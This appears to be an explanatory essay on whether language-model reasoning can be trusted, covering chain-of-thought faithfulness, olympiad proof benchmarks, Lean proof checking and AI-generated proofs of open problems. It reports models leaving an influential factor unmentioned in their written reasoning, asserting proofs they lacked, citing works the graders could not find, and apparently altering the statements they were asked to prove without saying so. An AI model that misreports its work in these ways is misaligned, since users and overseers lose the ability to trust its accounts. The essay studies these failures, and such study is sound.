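A model may need the text and still leave out something that affected its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave open-weight models a difficult diagnosis task. They counted the text as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. They then compared how often the model gave the right diagnosis with and without a particular fact about the patient. If the rates were 50% and 40%, for example, the fact would account for at least

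(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20%

of the right answers given with it. By this method, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the text was necessary, but the models almost never mentioned its influence. A patient's sex can be a good medical reason for a diagnosis, so the omission does not make the diagnosis wrong. It does mean that the text was incomplete.

### Inference that the model does not write down

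A model can also carry out steps of an inference internally. The steering experiments on validity and plausibility changed models' verdicts without revealing the steps behind them, but other studies have traced individual steps.

In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. As *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* recounts, they found activations for "Texas" between Dallas and Austin, although the model could have learned a direct association between the two cities. When they replaced these with the activations for "California", the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer. *ADAG* (2026) reports that another group found a very similar two-step process in Llama 3.1 8B.

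Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results in the activations at the dots. When the model had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. When the model was wrong, it had usually retrieved both numbers but not added them. In a simpler task with one fact, the researchers copied the activations at the dots from one question into another. The model then gave the first question's answer in 13% of cases, so the activations influenced the answer but usually did not determine it alone.

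In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the intermediate steps of a mathematics problem appeared inside Claude in the right order, although Claude had not written them. These examples are short, but they show that a model can combine retrieval and inference, such as by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then using that fact to find the state capital. They also show that an unfaithful or missing chain of thought does not prove that the model guessed.

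### What a chain of thought can certify

A complete and correct derivation proves that the answer is correct, even if the model found it another way. It also shows that the model produced a valid argument. People, too, sometimes guess a result before proving it, and their proofs are still valid.

A model's written derivation does not prove how it first reached the answer. Testing the model on altered versions of a problem predicts how it will do on similar problems better than reading its solution to the original does.

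Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for confirming correct ones. That is reasonable for a diagnosis or a factual comparison, where the text is rarely a complete proof and may omit the factor that decided the answer. It is too pessimistic about complete mathematical arguments, which a reader can check without knowing anything about the model.

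Discounting answers because their written reasoning is faulty can also be a mistake. After reinforcement learning, one of the models trained on swapped traces found a correct path through 99.5% of its mazes, but none of those paths came with a valid trace, so this rule would have rejected all of them. An invalid trace does not justify an answer, but the model may still have reached that answer by a reliable method that the trace does not describe.

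## Proofs graded by experts and checked by computer

Many olympiad problems state the conclusion and ask for a proof, so a solver gets marks only for deriving that conclusion.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Models already matched top contestants on its qualifying exams, such as the AIME, where answers are whole numbers. Each model tried each USAMO problem four times, and two experienced competitors independently graded each solution out of 7 points.

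The first problem fixes two positive integers, *k* and *d*. The solver must prove that for every large enough odd *n*, all the digits of *n*<sup>*k*</sup> in base 2*n* are greater than *d*. The graders gave 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, 2 for the bound and 1 for completing the argument.

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less. DeepSeek-R1's May version, o3 and o4-mini came out after the problems were public, so their training data may even have helped them.

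Flawed logic was the most common fault. Models dismissed crucial steps as "trivial", or checked a pattern for small numbers and asserted that it always held. In all four attempts at the last problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the graders could not find. Asked to find every positive integer *k* with a certain property, a model called QwQ worked out that all even numbers have it, then gave "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this on training that rewards a single final answer. The models almost always claimed success, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

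### Right answers without proofs

The USAMO and the AIME have different problems, so comparing scores on them does not isolate the effect of requiring a proof. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* compares answers and working on the same 200 new problems. Some of them ask for the best constant in an inequality, such as the largest *C* for which

*a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*)

for all positive *a* and *b*. Trying *a* = *b* = 1 gives 2 ≥ *C*, and 2 is the right answer. But this one case shows only that *C* cannot be larger than 2. To show that 2 always works, a solver needs something like

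*a* + *b* − 2√(*ab*) = (√*a* − √*b*)² ≥ 0.

A model that tries one case and stops gets the answer right without proving it.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and every check of the steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

Judged by answers alone, o3 was no better than GPT-4o, but it produced seven times as many solutions that passed every check.

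The second column probably understates what the models could do. On average, 85% of solutions failed the check for logical gaps, but the models may have been able to fill in some of the steps they skipped. The usual limit of 10,000 tokens also lowered some models' scores. With a higher limit, o3 passed every check on about 31% of the problems.

### From failing grades to full marks

Proof scores rose quickly after that. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. Publicly available models scored below 40% on the same exam, according to *MathArena* (2025). Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the gold medals were a smaller advance than they seemed, because in March models such as o3-mini already had much of what was needed to win one.

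A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI system to get a perfect IMO score, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives results for two other competitions, the 2026 USAMO and the Putnam.

| Exam | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 30% |
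| IMO 2025 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI systems | 83% each |
| Putnam 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with a proof-search system | 86% |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% |
| IMO 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 100% |

The exams differ in difficulty, and some of these systems made many attempts before submitting one, so the table shows the direction of change more reliably than its size. The competition's official graders gave the Putnam score, which would have placed the system among the top three human participants.

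For the 2026 USAMO, three language models graded each solution, and the lowest grade counted. People then reviewed the results, although on the two geometry problems they mostly relied on faults that the models had found. A single model could be far too generous as a grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone would have given Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66%, while the three models together gave it 46%. Human review raised that only to 47%.

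Models' claims to have found a proof have changed too. Dekoninck and colleagues also run BrokenArXiv, a test in which they ask models to prove plausible statements that recent research has refuted. These are conflict items for proofs, since the statement looks true but has no valid proof. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and wrote that it could not prove it in the other 91.

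Other models do worse. In the October edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 39.8%. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%, because each admission earns two points out of three. Gemini must therefore often have claimed a proof it did not have or changed the statement without disclosing the change.

### How Lean checks a proof

Expert graders can miss an error in a long proof. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, removes most of that risk. The argument about gold toasters that are time machines takes two lines:

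```
theorem toasters (T G M : Prop) (h1 : T → G) (h2 : G → M) : T → M :=
  fun t => h2 (h1 t)
```

The first line states the theorem. *T*, *G* and *M* can be any statements, such as "this is a toaster", "this is made of gold" and "this is a time machine". The premise h1 is "if *T*, then *G*", and h2 is "if *G*, then *M*". The conclusion, after the colon, is "if *T*, then *M*".

The second line is the proof. It assumes that *t* is a proof of *T*. Applying h1 to *t* gives a proof of *G*, and applying h2 to that gives a proof of *M*. Both steps use the rule that a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A together give a proof of B. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows a fixed rule of this kind.

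The kernel has no information about toasters, so whether a conclusion is absurd or believable doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts its proof. The argument about John Paul II has a believable conclusion, but it fails. Its premises are "if he was a pope, he lived at the Vatican" and "he lived at the Vatican", and the first can't be applied to the second because it needs a proof that he was a pope. The kernel checks longer proofs the same way, with more rules and thousands of steps.

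Writing a proof in Lean is much harder than writing one for people. Dekoninck and colleagues test models on this with theorems from recent papers, keeping only those whose proofs seem practical to write in Lean. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47% of 53 theorems and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 36%. A success is very strong evidence of a valid argument, but a model may have a good proof and be unable to express it in Lean, so a failure is only weak evidence against reasoning.

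### Theorems that nobody had proved

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether a model remembered it. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years*, the model had found solutions that were already in the literature. Even if those proofs were valid, they would show only that the model was good at finding them.

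The results of autumn 2026 are different. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. Faster methods existed, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2<sup>*δn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed *δ* greater than zero.

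In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof checked in Lean. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also published a refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found that paper's central algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model could not have copied OpenAI's proof.

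Many earlier results had assumed that the hypothesis was true, so a model that followed the literature would have expected the wrong answer. This makes the problem a conflict item. There was no known proof to recall, and the Lean proof shows that the argument is valid and doesn't merely sound right.

The same month, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient methods can approximate the best solutions to certain problems. It too came with a Lean version. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

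A model can still recall the ingredients of a new proof. OpenAI explained that the May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem relied on established ideas from algebraic number theory, a part of mathematics distant from the problem. Mathematicians also build on known results, and someone still has to combine them into a valid argument. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the standard of a top journal.

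### What the check leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to confirm that the statement has the same meaning as the original problem. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten results that OpenAI had released with Lean proofs that summer.

Small differences between a problem and its formal statement can matter. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, the result never goes below zero, so Lean would accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. A formal statement might also include contradictory premises by mistake, and then any conclusion can be proved from them.

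Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. For OpenAI's summer release, a mathematician had to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The release also listed the axioms behind each result, which matters because anyone can add an axiom in Lean and prove things from it. Dekoninck and colleagues use another program, Comparator, to check that a model has not changed the meaning of the statement it was supposed to prove.

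A valid proof also does not show how many failed attempts came before it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that won 30 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than gold required. The system began with 384 attempts at each problem, used its own models to judge each attempt 16 times, and accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements were favourable. Otherwise it revised the best attempts and tried again.

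If each attempt had only a 1% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of at least one correct proof would be

1 − 0.99<sup>384</sup> ≈ 0.98.

A system can therefore be reliable even when its model is not, as long as something picks out the correct proof. To find a proof in a few hundred attempts, though, the model must already produce valid steps far more often than chance, since there are about 10<sup>1,699</sup> possible texts of 1,000 characters drawn from a set of 50. Such a search also fits Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning.

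Moshkov and colleagues' system did not use Lean, so it had to judge for itself which proofs were correct. At the end of the contest, its internal scores implied a total of about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which the graders gave one point each. A separate panel of models made the same mistake, so adding more model judges may not remove such errors.

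### Whether the ability carries over to other fields

Medicine, law and everyday life have no equivalent of Lean. Researchers disagree about whether success in mathematics is evidence of good reasoning there.

A proof is correct or not, and a program runs or fails, which gives developers a clear signal for training. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a model may benefit from this signal without learning a general reasoning process. In his account, it only has to see enough examples of reasoning steps to put together a plausible result, which something else can then verify. If he is right, a model could prove new theorems and still give answers that are only plausible in a field where neither its training nor its users can check the result so clearly.

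Kim and Jung's multiple-choice results give this reading some weak support, since GPT-5 mini coped worse with a missing right answer outside mathematics.

Bubeck's view supports the opposite reading. Asked whether the model had relied on Lean for the unit distance proof, he told Quanta Magazine that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". Moshkov and colleagues' system also worked entirely in ordinary language. Without a proof checker to correct them, these models must be able to track assumptions, detect when a step does not follow and abandon a failed approach. Those abilities would be useful in any field, because validity does not depend on subject matter.

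The second reading is more convincing for deductive arguments, such as applying a clear legal rule to agreed facts. But much reasoning outside mathematics is not deductive. A doctor who infers a disease from symptoms usually reaches a conclusion that is only likely, and one more test result can overturn it, whereas adding a premise never invalidates a valid proof. A model could therefore be excellent at proofs and still misjudge how likely a diagnosis is or which missing fact would change it, and proof scores measure neither ability.
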